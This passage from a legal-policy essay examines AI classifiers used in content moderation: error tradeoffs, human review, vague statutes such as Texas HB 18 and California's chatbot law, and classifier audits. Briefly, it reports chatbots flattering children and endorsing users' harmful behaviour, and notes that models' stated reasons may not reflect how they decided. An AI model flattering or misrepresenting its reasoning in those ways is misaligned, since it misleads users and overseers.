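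A contextual model that also reads the sender's other messages can do better. For example, a remark that he had been practising supports the attack interpretation, because somebody running an errand probably wouldn't have written it. An interpretation based on facts like this is the kind of evidence about the individual that critics of the rodeo verdict want.

The quality of an inference about intent depends on the evidence about the person, not on how the reader learned to interpret it. The model learned what such remarks tend to mean from other people's sentences, which again raises the objection that inferred intent is only typical wording. But jurors also learned from other people what a grudge sounds like, so the same objection would apply to them.

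A model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer. I think a person should therefore check that the messages they cite exist and support the conclusion before an operator relies on them for anything serious. An operator that holds three months of conversation but gives the model one line has chosen to rely on thin evidence. Section 192 has a similar effect because it requires companies to use the relevant information reasonably available to them.

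### Choosing errors in advance

The volume of content makes it hard to read each case carefully. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) reports that in the last quarter of 2020, Facebook took action on more than 105 million pieces of content, or about 1.1 million a day, not counting spam and fake accounts. YouTube removed more than 9.3 million videos. Even if Facebook were right 99% of the time, it would have made about 11,000 mistakes a day, and these figures exclude everything it considered and left alone.

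Douek argues that mistakes are inevitable at this scale, even with unlimited staff, because platforms make so many decisions and some of them are hard. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, so whoever designs the system chooses which way it will err, whether or not they admit it. Douek concludes that platforms should make this choice openly and defend it, instead of treating every wrong decision as an isolated lapse.

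The choice between removing too much and removing too little was unusually visible early in the pandemic. Platforms sent their moderators home and relied more on software, and Facebook, Twitter and YouTube all announced that they expected more mistakes. They chose to remove more posts rather than leave up more harmful ones, and wrongly took down some lawful posts.

Douek's article considers three objections. The first is that smaller platforms could take more care over each post. Douek answers that splitting up the companies would not reduce the total amount of speech to moderate. The second is that American free speech law does not allow speakers to be wrongly silenced for a general benefit. Douek answers that law always distributes errors, for example through burdens of proof, and that American doctrine puts nearly all of them on one side. The third is that speech and safety have no common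 unit. Justice Scalia compared such balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Douek thinks this objection is overstated, because judges who claim only to apply categories are balancing too, but concedes that private companies have no constitutional mandate to balance speech against safety.

The third objection is more damaging to a threshold based on the relative harm of errors than to Douek's general point. Nobody can show that a missed threat is nine times as bad as a false alarm, rather than five or fifty times. A ratio of five gives a threshold of 17%, and a ratio of fifty gives 2%. An operator that publishes its ratio at least lets other people dispute it.

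Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, criticises a later article in which Douek developed the view that regulators should look more at whole systems and less at individual posts. Klonick agrees that moderation is a system, but says scholars had long described it as one. Klonick's more serious objection is that presenting the two approaches as alternatives endangers the transparency and procedural protections that users have only recently won.

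I think Douek is right that platforms have to choose error rates, and Klonick is right that this can't replace a user's chance to contest a decision. An acceptable error rate justifies running the system, but it isn't a reason to act against a particular person. Rodeo organisers who announced in advance that they would tolerate a 49.9% error rate would still have no answer to a spectator who had paid. Douek's article suggests a way to combine the two, which is to give users stronger protections when the consequences are more serious. Attaching an information link to every post that mentions 5G needs little justification in each case, whereas closing somebody's account needs much more.

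### Whether human review closes the gap

The usual remedy is for software to flag cases and a person to decide. Whether this works depends on how many flags there are and how independently the reviewers judge them.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, measured how long such decisions take. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed, choose the legal provision that applied and explain their reasons. Some worked alone, some had an AI assistant that suggested one provision with a short rationale, and some had an assistant that set out arguments for and against several provisions. When the AI was right, the median decision took 204 seconds with the single suggestion and 236 seconds with the arguments.

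Professional moderators would probably be quicker than the participants, but the participants were judging single posts, not long conversations. The next table applies the 204 seconds to the million conversations and adds two invented teams of reviewers. Both teams confirm 90% of the real threats, but the careful team rejects 90% of the false alarms and the deferential team only half.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
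|---|---|---|
| Conversations to review | 10,890 | 1,899 |
| Hours of work | 617 | 108 |
| Precision before review | 8% | 47% |
| Precision after careful review | 45% | 89% |
| Precision after deferential review | 14% | 62% |

If an operator handles a million conversations a day, reviewing classifier A's flags takes about 77 people working eight hours each. Even after careful review, more than half the users they confirm as threats are harmless. Classifier B's flags take about 14 people, and after careful review, the share of confirmed users who are real threats is high enough that most judges would accept it for an arrest. Review works best when the classifier is already good. An operator that can't afford 77 reviewers might cut each review to thirty seconds, but *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderation, cites earlier research that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention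 and judgment.

The important question is therefore how often people defer to a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Moderation software often requires this extra effort, since reviewers can confirm a flag with one click but must fill in a form to reject it.

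Sekwenz and colleagues found a similar effect and a way to reduce it. When the assistant made a single suggestion and it was wrong, only 46% of participants chose the correct provision. When the assistant instead gave arguments for and against several provisions, 74% did, even though the researchers had given the wrong provision the stronger arguments. Each decision took about half a minute longer. When the AI was right, the single suggestion led to slightly more correct answers (87% against 82%), but this difference could be due to chance.

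These results don't transfer directly to false alarms. All the posts with a wrong suggestion were illegal, and the AI had only named the wrong offence, so the experiment didn't test whether participants would clear an innocent user. When the wrong provision was too broad, participants who saw the arguments chose severe measures such as removal in 92% of cases, compared with 82% for those who saw a single suggestion. That difference could also be chance, but the arguments didn't make people more lenient.

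Studies of experts are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found excessive reliance on automated advice and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. All four that found no excessive reliance tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, and where experts on realistic tasks did rely too much on the advice, the evidence was much weaker. Trained moderators with enough time may therefore behave more like the careful team in the table. But with classifier A they would still see eleven false alarms for each real threat, and I suspect many would start making the opposite mistake of dismissing flags by habit.

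Review also reduces users' privacy, which the table leaves out. With classifier A, strangers would read the harmless private conversations of 9,990 innocent users to find at most 900 threats. That loss of privacy belongs in C_FP, along with the reviewers' wages, when the operator sets the threshold for review.

Even a careful reviewer who had only the rifle message and its score would have to guess which of the two explanations is right. The earlier conversation may settle it, and sometimes the easiest way to get new evidence is to ask the user. Asking isn't always safe, since it may warn someone who is planning an attack. In those cases the operator has to decide on the evidence it already has or leave the question to the police, who can ask Ellis whether he is expecting his rifle back.

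## Vague terms and the substitutes lawmakers have tried

Asking Ellis about his rifle can resolve the doubt about the rifle message, which concerns a fact. No inquiry can establish whether a sad song "glorifies" suicide, because the doubt is about what the word means. A better model helps less here because, although it can consider the whole song and its audience, it can't determine what the legislature meant the word to cover if the legislature never decided.

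American courts can strike down a law for this defect, under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court gave two main reasons:

- Fair notice: people of ordinary intelligence must have a reasonable chance to know what the law prohibits, so that they can obey it.
- Arbitrary enforcement: a law without clear standards lets police, prosecutors and juries decide each case by their own preferences.

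When a law restricting speech is vague, people avoid saying lawful things for fear of breaking it. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on groups "annoying" passers-by, because conduct that annoys some people does not annoy others.

A legal standard can require semantic judgment without being vague. What counts as a threat depends on context, but courts have spent decades working it out, and a few hard cases don't make a law void. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court explained that it tolerates more vagueness in rules for businesses, which can take legal advice, and in laws with only civil penalties. Requiring that a violation be knowing can also make a law less vague. Laws that restrict speech have to be clearer. The European Court of Human Rights similarly requires that people be able to foresee, with advice if necessary,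 what a restriction on speech means for them.

### Texas and content that "glorifies"

Texas's HB 18, the SCOPE Act, requires social media companies to have a strategy for keeping certain content away from users they know to be minors. Besides sexual material that the penal code already defines, the law covers content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, substance abuse, bullying, harassment or grooming.

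Federal district judge Robert Pitman blocked this duty in August 2024, two days before it would have taken effect. The trade associations CCIA and NetChoice had sued on behalf of members such as Google and Meta. Pitman found that the Act left terms such as "glorifies" and "grooming" undefined, asked at what point drinking becomes substance abuse, and concluded that an attorney general could enforce the law selectively. In February 2025, in a case brought by students and others, he blocked further provisions as "unconstitutionally vague", according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas’ social media law takes another hit with temporary blocks* (2025). FIRE, the free speech organisation behind that case, defended the ruling in its *Fifth Circuit Response Brief* (2025) and also argued that the Act was a prior restraint, a system that suppresses speech before publication.

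The plaintiffs' examples are good tests. Brandon Closson, who posts about living with bipolar disorder, had shared a comic video of a gorilla drinking beer to illustrate a last binge before getting sober. An image classifier could easily mistake it for a celebration of drinking. A contextual model would probably get it right, since Closson warned viewers against doing the same. A 16-year-old plaintiff worried about songs that refer to suicide. A model could establish every fact about such a song and still be unable to classify it, because readers will disagree about whether it glorifies suicide or offers consolation.

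On 24 July 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas kept the duty blocked for a different reason. Writing for the majority in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, Douglas (2026) held that a federal statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, overrides the duty. Section 230 forbids treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and under the court's precedents it bars any duty that would necessarily require a company to monitor, alter or remove users' content. The court therefore did not rule on vagueness.

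Judge Ho dissented on this point, arguing that HB 18 regulates how a company selects and arranges posts, which is the company's own speech and therefore outside Section 230. The Act also requires only reasonable steps, not perfect results. Ho would have asked the Supreme Court of Texas to interpret the Act, which is one way to resolve vagueness without striking a law down.

The trade associations have a preliminary injunction, but there is no appellate ruling on whether "glorifies" is too vague. If the majority is right, better drafting would not have saved the Texas duty, because even a precise duty would require companies to monitor what users post. Another federal appeals court took a view closer to Ho's in 2024, in a case against TikTok, so the US Supreme Court may eventually have to resolve the disagreement.

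The students lost their injunction because they could not show that platforms would probably remove their posts. A YouTube executive had declared that the company might have to withhold from known minors everything that mentions self-harm. Douglas found that this was little evidence of what YouTube would probably do, and that there was no evidence platforms would filter every post containing a word from the statute. The vaguer a duty is, the harder it is for speakers to prove how a company will interpret it, so the people whose posts would be removed may be unable to challenge the duty before it takes effect.

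### Flattery "disproportionate to the context"

Adam's Law, California's statute on chatbots and children, requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a companion chatbot from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The Act defines none of these words.

Suppose a nine-year-old and a seventeen-year-old each show a chatbot the same four-line poem, and it replies, "This is one of the best poems I've ever read." A kind grandparent might say much the same to the nine-year-old, but the reply could badly mislead the seventeen-year-old, who may be deciding whether to pay for a writing course. If either child has just written that nobody likes her, the reply might be kind or might be a way to keep her talking. A model can use the age, the poem and the earlier messages as context,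 but judging whether the praise is "disproportionate" also requires a baseline, and the Act doesn't specify whether that is the praise a parent, a teacher or an honest critic would give.

Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) records that an earlier draft would have prohibited "excessively sycophantic" responses and defined the term. A response was sycophantic if it validated the user's preferences with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement. It was excessively sycophantic if it was also likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, wording taken from California's privacy law. The definition gave lawyers more guidance, but a classifier would have had to estimate a reply's effect on the user's autonomy. The final wording at least depends mostly on what is in the conversation.

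The clause doesn't give operators fair notice of whether a single reply breaks it, since two conscientious operators could disagree about the poem. It gives better notice about whole systems. The committee's analysis cites a study in *Science* in which chatbots endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. An operator could make a similar comparison for praise by having teachers respond to a sample of children's work and checking how much more enthusiastic the chatbot is. That would show whether the product flatters without anyone judging each compliment. Because the duty is to take reasonable measures, an operator with such a test would have a respectable defence.

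The clause only partly protects against arbitrary enforcement. Children and parents can sue only over actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. But the attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys can all seek penalties, and they may disagree about what counts as flattery. Negligence is enough for a penalty, so the clause lacks the knowledge requirement that helps vague laws survive constitutional challenges.

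The clause's chances in court depend largely on whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. The committee's staff argue that the state can restrict an AI operating on its own, and a federal judge in Florida rejected a First Amendment defence by the chatbot company Character.AI in 2025. If other courts agree, the clause will probably survive as a civil rule about a commercial product. If they treat the replies as the company's speech, it is about as open to challenge as HB 18 was when it came before Judge Pitman. Courts are less likely to avoid the question by relying on Section 230 this time, because the chatbot writes the praise itself.

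### Fixed limits in German copyright law

A 2019 EU directive requires large platforms to make best efforts to keep unlicensed copyrighted works off their services, which in practice means using filters. But copyright law permits quotation, parody and pastiche, and a filter that recognises a song cannot determine whether a video parodies it. One alternative to vague terms like these is a numerical limit.

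Germany's implementing act, in force since August 2021, tells the filter when to hold back. A user's upload counts as presumably lawful if it contains less than half of the other person's work, combines it with something else, and uses only a minor amount. For non-commercial uploads, that means up to:

- 15 seconds of a film or video;
- 15 seconds of a soundtrack;
- 160 characters of a text;
- 125 kilobytes of an image, which the user may show in full.

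Users who exceed these limits can still mark the upload as legally permitted when the filter is about to block it. In either case, the platform must generally keep the upload online until any complaint by the rights holder is decided.

The numerical limits only determine who has to act first. Below the limit, the rights holder must complain before the platform removes anything. A clip's length doesn't settle whether it is lawful, since a 12-second clip can infringe copyright and a 40-second one can be a lawful parody. The limits give users and platforms clear notice, and a computer can apply them without understanding the video.

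The drawback is that the limits apply regardless of a use's purpose. A fifteen-second clip can show the winning goal in a football match, which may account for most of the footage's value. A scholar who quotes 170 characters has to take an extra step, while someone who reposts a photograph can get under the limit by saving it at lower quality. The act partly addresses this by letting rights holders with a good record have an upload blocked during a complaint if a person has reviewed it and found that it seriously harms their business.

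In *Poland v Parliament* (2022), Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the Copyright Directive's filtering duty as a violation of free expression. The Court upheld the duty, but only because the directive contains safeguards for lawful uploads. It held that a filter that might not "distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. It also held that the law may not require platforms to block content if they would have to assess it independently to recognise that it is illegal, a limit the Court had already set in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019).

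The Court didn't explain how many mistakes are compatible with "adequately". The question doesn't arise for short extracts under the German limits, which exempt them from filtering. It remains open for longer extracts, though a contextual model that recognises most parodies would presumably come closer to adequate than a matching tool that recognises none.

Fixed limits work tolerably in copyright because the amount copied is somewhat related to the harm. No such quantity exists for threats. "I'll kill you" is 13 characters long, and it can be a joke or a crime. The nearest equivalents are facts such as the age gap between two users or the number of messages sent after someone has blocked the sender. These can support a suspicion but don't replace semantic judgment.

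### Minimum standards of accuracy

Lawmakers can also leave the definition as it is and regulate the tool's errors. The EU does this with a verbal standard, requiring message-scanning tools to be "sufficiently reliable". Britain has gone further and adopted a scoring system, though the scores are easy to misread.

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can order a company to use accredited technology against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse. The technology must first meet minimum standards of accuracy that the government has approved. The draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) groups the standards under technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability, each with several objectives. A developer answers questions on each objective, and an assessor awards 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 for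 evidence with notable limitations and 0 for missing or misleading evidence. The points become a score out of 100. To pass, a tool needs:

- at least 80 for the objective on performance metrics;
- at least 40 for every other objective;
- at least 60 for each of the four groups;
- at least 60 overall, on a weighted average of the groups.

The last requirement is redundant, because four scores of at least 60 cannot average less than 60. The others measure documentation. If the performance objective had five questions, a developer with excellent evidence on four and none on the fifth would get 20 of 25 points, a score of exactly 80. That does not mean the tool finds 80% of the illegal content. A tool that flags 1% of harmless posts and one that flags 0.01% could both get full marks, if their developers had tested them thoroughly and found them suitable for their purpose. The standards require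 testing of the false positive rate and "other appropriate performance metrics", but they set no maximum false positive rate and do not name recall.

In December 2024, Ofcom's *Technology Notices Consultation* raised the possibility of a stricter process that added independent performance tests, in which an assessor would run all tools of the same kind on the same data. In May 2026, Ofcom backed the documentary audit alone and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The UK government published its *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) that September.

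Regulators have good reasons not to set one error rate for every service. A false positive rate of 0.1% would mean ten mistakes on a forum with 10,000 harmless posts, but about 11.7 million on the 11.7 billion items that Microsoft processed in 2023. Definitions also differ, and one respondent to the consultation noted that a classifier built to find sexual extortion may label the solicitation of abuse images as benign. Ofcom accepts that terrorism content can require nuanced contextual judgment, and says it will consider how a tool performs on a particular service when deciding whether to order its use.

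Ofcom's argument against prescribing common test data is less convincing. Britain's National Crime Agency had wanted tests with a stated ratio of illegal to harmless material, but Ofcom replied that it would have no simple way to know whether developers had run them honestly. An independent tester would have removed that problem, which also affects the audit because it relies on tests that developers run themselves.

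In June 2025, Ofcom proposed a measure for its codes of practice, which apply without an individual order. Companies would assess whether accurate and effective "proactive technology", meaning tools that look for content before anybody reports it, exists for a range of harms (announcement reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Ofcom sets out additional safety measures under the OSA regime*, 2025). The draft criteria covered matters such as suitable testing, the balance between precision and recall, and human review, but they also let companies choose the numbers.

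The proposals covered grooming, fraud, illegal suicide content and new images of child abuse. Under the decisions of November 2026, described in Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), software will have to judge unfamiliar content only for the images. For terrorism, Ofcom recommends hash matching, as it had done for intimate images in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026). Against grooming, it strengthened measures that stop strangers from contacting children, which don't require software to interpret a conversation. Ofcom will consult next spring on the harms that depend most on context. Hash matching and contact limits are easier to defend than a classifier for fraud or suicide content, but they leave platforms relying mostly on users' complaints to deal with new text.

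### Certification without a standard

The United States has taken a looser approach since the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000. Schools and libraries that receive federal discounts on internet access must certify that they use a "technology protection measure", in practice a filter, against images that are obscene, child pornography or, when minors are using the computers, "harmful to minors". All three standards are semantic, and the third depends partly on whether an image has serious value for minors.

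The Federal Communications Commission had to write the rules. Many schools and libraries pointed out that no filter blocked everything the Act covered and that every filter also blocked lawful material, so an honest librarian might be signing a false statement. In its 2001 order, the Commission declined to define how effective a filter had to be. It presumed that Congress did not mean to penalise institutions that acted reasonably and in good faith with the technology available.

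Certification spared thousands of small institutions from measuring error rates, and the rule has never gone out of date. The filters of 2001 relied heavily on lists of web addresses and words, even though the Act concerned images. A school that replaces such a filter with a modern image classifier signs the same certificate. But the regulator cannot tell from the certificate whether a school's filter is excellent or very poor. In practice, the company that sells the filter decides what "harmful to minors" means.

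The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), although the trial court had found that filters blocked many harmless pages. The leading opinion relied on the fact that an adult could simply ask a librarian to unblock a page or turn the filter off. This safeguard depends on a librarian being available to ask. A teenager whose message to a friend never arrives may not know that a filter blocked it.

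### Microdirectives

The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argued in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that technology will remove the need to choose between vague and rigid laws. They start from Kaplow's point that precise rules cost more to write than standards. If machines can cheaply predict what a standard would require in each situation, and phones or dashboards can deliver the answer at once, the law can be both precise and adapted to the case. Casey and Niblett call such instructions microdirectives. A car, for example, would display the lawful speed for its driver, the stretch of road and the weather, replacing both a posted limit of 55 and a general duty to drive reasonably.

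The idea fits chatbots better than drivers, because the recipient is already a computer. Before praising a child's poem, a chatbot could submit the conversation to an official model and receive "permitted" or "too strong". This would seem to answer both complaints against vague laws, because every operator would have notice before acting and a prosecutor could not apply different ideas of flattery to rival companies.

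The difficulty is that legislators would state a goal, such as protecting children from manipulative praise, but engineers would choose the classifier's examples and prompt. In von Cossel's tests on German hate speech law, changing how he posed the question more than doubled some models' precision. Unelected engineers would therefore decide more cases than the legislators who drafted the statute.

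Contesting a directive is harder still. Suppose the official model rules that a song glorifies suicide. If the model's output is the law, the singer can dispute only whether the model really produced that answer. If a court can overrule the model, the old standard still exists and the directive is a prediction of what the court would decide. Such predictions are useful, but courts must still interpret the vague standard in every appeal.

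Directives also change differently from laws. A legislature amends a statute by public vote, and a court that changes its interpretation gives reasons. An update to a model could make thousands of posts unlawful overnight, perhaps without anyone intending it. Requiring the government to publish each version and protect people who relied on the old one would reduce this problem, but it would do less to maintain the supply of new judgments. Models learn what a standard means from decided cases, and courts will decide fewer of them if people simply obey the machine.

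Precise answers also help people who want to evade the law. A fraudster could reword a message until the model cleared it. Ofcom avoided a fixed list of fraud indicators for this reason, and a model that answers unlimited questions would help fraudsters more than a list would.

A more modest version, which borrows from the German copyright act, avoids much of this. If an official model answered "permitted", an operator that relied on the answer in good faith would be protected. An answer of "too strong" would have no legal effect, but could prompt a person to review the case. The answers would give notice without replacing the legal standard, and nobody could be held liable because of a mistaken one. The government would have to limit repeated queries and be able to withdraw the protection from anyone who manipulates the model. Flattery is a reasonable place to try this, and a much better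 one than threats, because the operators are identifiable companies and a wrong clearance does limited damage.

### Whether a statute should name a method

AB 1988's reference to contextual analysis was an attempt to improve results by regulating the method. HB 18 went further by requiring a strategy that includes a list of content to block, hash-sharing technology, a database of keywords that people use to evade filters, and human reviews of how well the filtering works. These tools suit copies and known slang but are poorly suited to deciding whether a new post glorifies an eating disorder, so a company could use all of them and still miss most of the content the Act describes.

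If a law names a method such as hash matching, an inspector can check whether a company uses it much more easily than whether the company's judgments are reasonable, and the company knows exactly what to buy. This works when the method nearly defines the task, as hash matching does for finding known images. A law can also sensibly exclude a method that plainly cannot do the job, such as using word lists alone to identify threats.

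If a law affirmatively requires contextual analysis, an operator could satisfy its wording with a cheap model that receives one earlier message. A court would then have to decide how much context counts, so the requirement brings back the vagueness it was supposed to reduce. It might also become outdated as technology changes, whereas the Children's Internet Protection Act has continued to apply through several generations of filters because it names a function rather than a technique.

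Lawmakers would do better to specify what information the system receives. A statute could require the operator to assess a flagged message together with the rest of the conversation and any earlier conversations it already holds and may lawfully use. Section 192 of the Online Safety Act comes close to this, though it doesn't specify which messages count. Under such a rule, any kind of model assessing the rifle message would also receive the three months of messages about Ellis. The rule would also mean processing more of what users write in private, so a legislature that adopts it should limit how long operators may keep those conversations.

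## Auditing a classifier against a legal definition

A rule about which messages a classifier must receive is fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector can compare it with the operator's logs. It is much harder to check whether the classifier then gives the right answers. An auditor can look into three separate things:

- Procedure: whether the company has a method for detecting the content that the law describes.
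- Adherence: whether the company follows that method.
- Outcome: whether the classifier's decisions match the legal definition.

Suppose an operator's written procedure is to send every message that scores above 0.95 to a moderator within an hour. An auditor reads the procedure, confirms that moderators received all these messages in time, and reports full compliance. If the classifier scores most real threats at 0.6, the operator is missing most of them, and the audit would not reveal this.

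Existing laws mostly concentrate on procedure and adherence, and leave the outcome largely to the company's own tests.

| Law | Procedure | Adherence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law, section 21814 (California, chatbots and children) | Yes | Yes | The auditor describes the tests of the operator's safeguards |
| Digital Services Act, Article 15 (EU) | No | No | The company publishes its own accuracy figures |
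| Digital Services Act, Article 37 (EU) | Yes | Yes | The auditor may run tests, and must if there are reasonable doubts |
| Part 504 (New York, banks) | Yes | Yes | The bank tests its own software |

### Adam's Law

Operators must have an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before they first offer a companion chatbot if that is later, and every two years after that. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which probably covers many companies that make only companion chatbots.

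Under the text in GovBuddy, the audit assesses "internal controls, processes, and systems", and the auditor reports whether the operator has established and followed policies to comply with the law. The report must also document the testing of how well the operator's safeguards work, which is the closest the audit comes to measuring outcomes. The law sets no standard for those tests, so an operator could document a test of its classifier on just fifty obvious messages.

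The crisis clause is especially hard to audit this way. An auditor can check that every threat the operator determined to be credible and imminent led to a parental notice or a helpline link, but an operator that made no determinations passes automatically.

Auditors have a right to the documentation they reasonably need, but the law doesn't mention whether they may run the classifier or read conversations. Operators may forbid them from copying documents or taking notes.

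The legislature wrote two versions of section 21814, and which one applies depends on another bill, AB 1405, which became law in September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law creates a public registry of AI auditors with rules on their independence. The shorter version of section 21814 should therefore apply, which omits a requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 also requires registered auditors to describe an audit's limitations, including any material gaps in access, so if an auditor never ran the classifier, the report should disclose that.

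From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out these audits, but existing operators need their first audit by that same day. Most first audits will presumably take place in 2028, before registration is required. On a literal reading, AB 1405's rules on independence and reporting bind only registered auditors, so they would not apply to first audits done by unregistered ones.

The attorney general receives a summary that a company officer attests to, but not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can get the full report only "for cause" and with redactions, and it stays confidential, though the state can use it in enforcement. The public gets a high-level summary. An earlier version of the bill, described in CalMatters, would have sent every full report to the attorney general and required an annual public report on the audits. Another earlier version, which the Assembly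 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July, also had annual audits, official audit regulations and access for researchers to anonymised data. Without these provisions, outsiders will have no way to compare two operators' error rates.

*Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), from an industry group led by the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the audits. It argued that there were too few AI auditors, and that they would have to judge how a hypothetical child would react to a chatbot, when "severe" emotional harm is highly subjective. Both objections apply more to an outcome audit than to a check of documents, which may help explain why the final law requires so little about outcomes. California's wider framework has the same limit. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405 and SB 813, a companion law on verification organisations,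 both define a covered audit as an assessment of controls, processes or systems.

### The Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online services to report on their content moderation at least once a year. A service that uses automated tools must include indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error, and the largest services must break these down by language. The article doesn't specify whether accuracy is measured against the law or the company's own rules.

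Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest services to pay for an independent audit every year. It now applies to ChatGPT, because the European Commission designated the chatbot as a very large online search engine in August 2026. The first audited period starts four months after designation, so ChatGPT's first audit report should be complete by about the end of 2027.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives auditors access to all the data they need, including personal data, and to the company's systems and testing environments. The company should not restrict their methods. Auditors must also check that published information is free of material error, which should cover the Article 15 accuracy figures. The recitals mention independently reproducing such figures. Auditors therefore have the power to do a full outcome audit.

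Two rules make it easy to carry out a less demanding audit. Auditors always have to test the company's internal controls, but they have to test whether the company actually meets an obligation only if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary. They also base their criteria on benchmarks that the company supplies. If the company meets a benchmark but the auditor thinks the benchmark is poor, the verdict is "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance.

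*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared the first risk assessments and audit reports under the act. The accounting firm EY, whose clients included Google, Meta and Snapchat, typically checked 25 items from any population larger than 250, and at least 40 if it found an exception. These sample sizes make sense for checking a routine control. Finding no errors in 25 items gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 11%, and finding one error in 40 gives almost the same assurance. But the samples are far too small to measure recall, because if one post in 1,000 is illegal, a random sample of 25 has about a 2.5% chance of containing any illegal post.

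The companies' own figures tell outsiders somewhat more, though they are hard to interpret:

- LinkedIn samples content that its systems have flagged, which measures precision but not recall.
- YouTube has people review random samples to estimate how much violating material its systems missed, but its report gives no sample size.
- Meta's report mentions "continuous testing" without elaborating.
- Snapchat reviews a random sample every day and gives a margin of error of 5%.

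Snapchat's method is the best documented, but its margin of error is uninformative. If the margin is five percentage points and 0.1% of posts break the rules, the estimate can't be used to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 4%. If the margin is 5% of the estimate, Snapchat would need to review about 1.5 million posts for each estimate. The figure also combines illegal posts with posts that only break Snapchat's terms, so it doesn't separately measure how well the company applies the law.

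The 2026 Digital Services Act risk reports are now public. Scott and Jahangir (2026) call such documents legalistic and often hard to understand in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, and they have built a library of them that AI assistants can search. The library makes it easier to compare the companies' methods, but it can't supply sample sizes that the companies left out.

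Regulators can investigate outcomes themselves. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta's measures against scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram were not effective. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), users had seen millions of these advertisements billions of times, and the risk had remained largely unchanged over four annual risk reports. Meta can still contest the finding. The number of advertisements that got through is good evidence of a large failure, but calculating recall also requires the number that Meta blocked.

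### Bank transaction monitoring

Banks were using software to help meet a vague legal standard long before chatbot operators were. Under federal rules, an American bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. Software flags transactions that match certain patterns, such as repeated cash deposits just under the $10,000 reporting threshold, and investigators decide which ones to report.

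Part 504 of the New York financial regulator's rules, in force since 2017, sets requirements for transaction-monitoring software at state-supervised banks. A bank must document its scenarios, thresholds and assumptions, and keep checking that they are still relevant. It must test the system end to end, before and after introducing it, including the detection logic, input data and results, but the rule sets no maximum error rate. Each year the board or a senior officer must certify compliance.

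This rule demands more than Adam's Law, which doesn't require a chatbot operator to write down its threshold. Its testing requirement also covers results, which brings it closer to an outcome audit, but the bank does the testing and defines success. The regulator's original proposal would have barred banks from changing their software to make up for a lack of staff to review its alerts, but the final rule dropped that ban.

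A federal case shows why the ban would have been useful. In 2018 prosecutors accused U.S. Bank, a national bank that Part 504 does not cover, of capping its alerts according to how many investigators it had. The bank had tested the cap by having investigators review transactions just below the threshold. Between 30% and 80% of those transactions led to a suspicious activity report, and the bank then stopped the tests.

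Sampling just below the threshold was the right method, and it worked. But banks seldom learn whether a customer they reported was laundering money, so the test measures whether the software's results match the suspicions of the bank's investigators. That is arguably the right comparison for a "reason to suspect" standard, provided the investigators know what counts as suspicious under the law.

### How an outcome audit works

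Suppose an operator uses a classifier to find threats among a million conversations, and an auditor wants to measure how well the classifier's decisions match a statutory definition.

1. Fix the definition. The auditor turns the statute into a codebook, a list of questions with rules for combining the answers, and decides whether to judge messages, conversations or users. Under the wording of AB 1988, California's lapsed bill on crisis expressions, the auditor would have to settle whether a 10% chance of intent "reasonably indicates" it. If no court has decided such a point, the auditor should report results under both readings. Otherwise the audit measures only whether the company shares the auditor's opinion.
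2. Fix the system. The auditor records the model version, the prompt, the threshold, the context that the model receives and any filter that runs before it. Rewording the prompt can change a model's precision a great deal, as it did in von Cossel's experiments, so a new prompt should count as a new classifier.
3. Draw the sample. The auditor picks conversations at random from all traffic, including those the operator has since removed. On a platform that removes what it flags, a sample taken after moderation contains only harmless posts and the system's misses.
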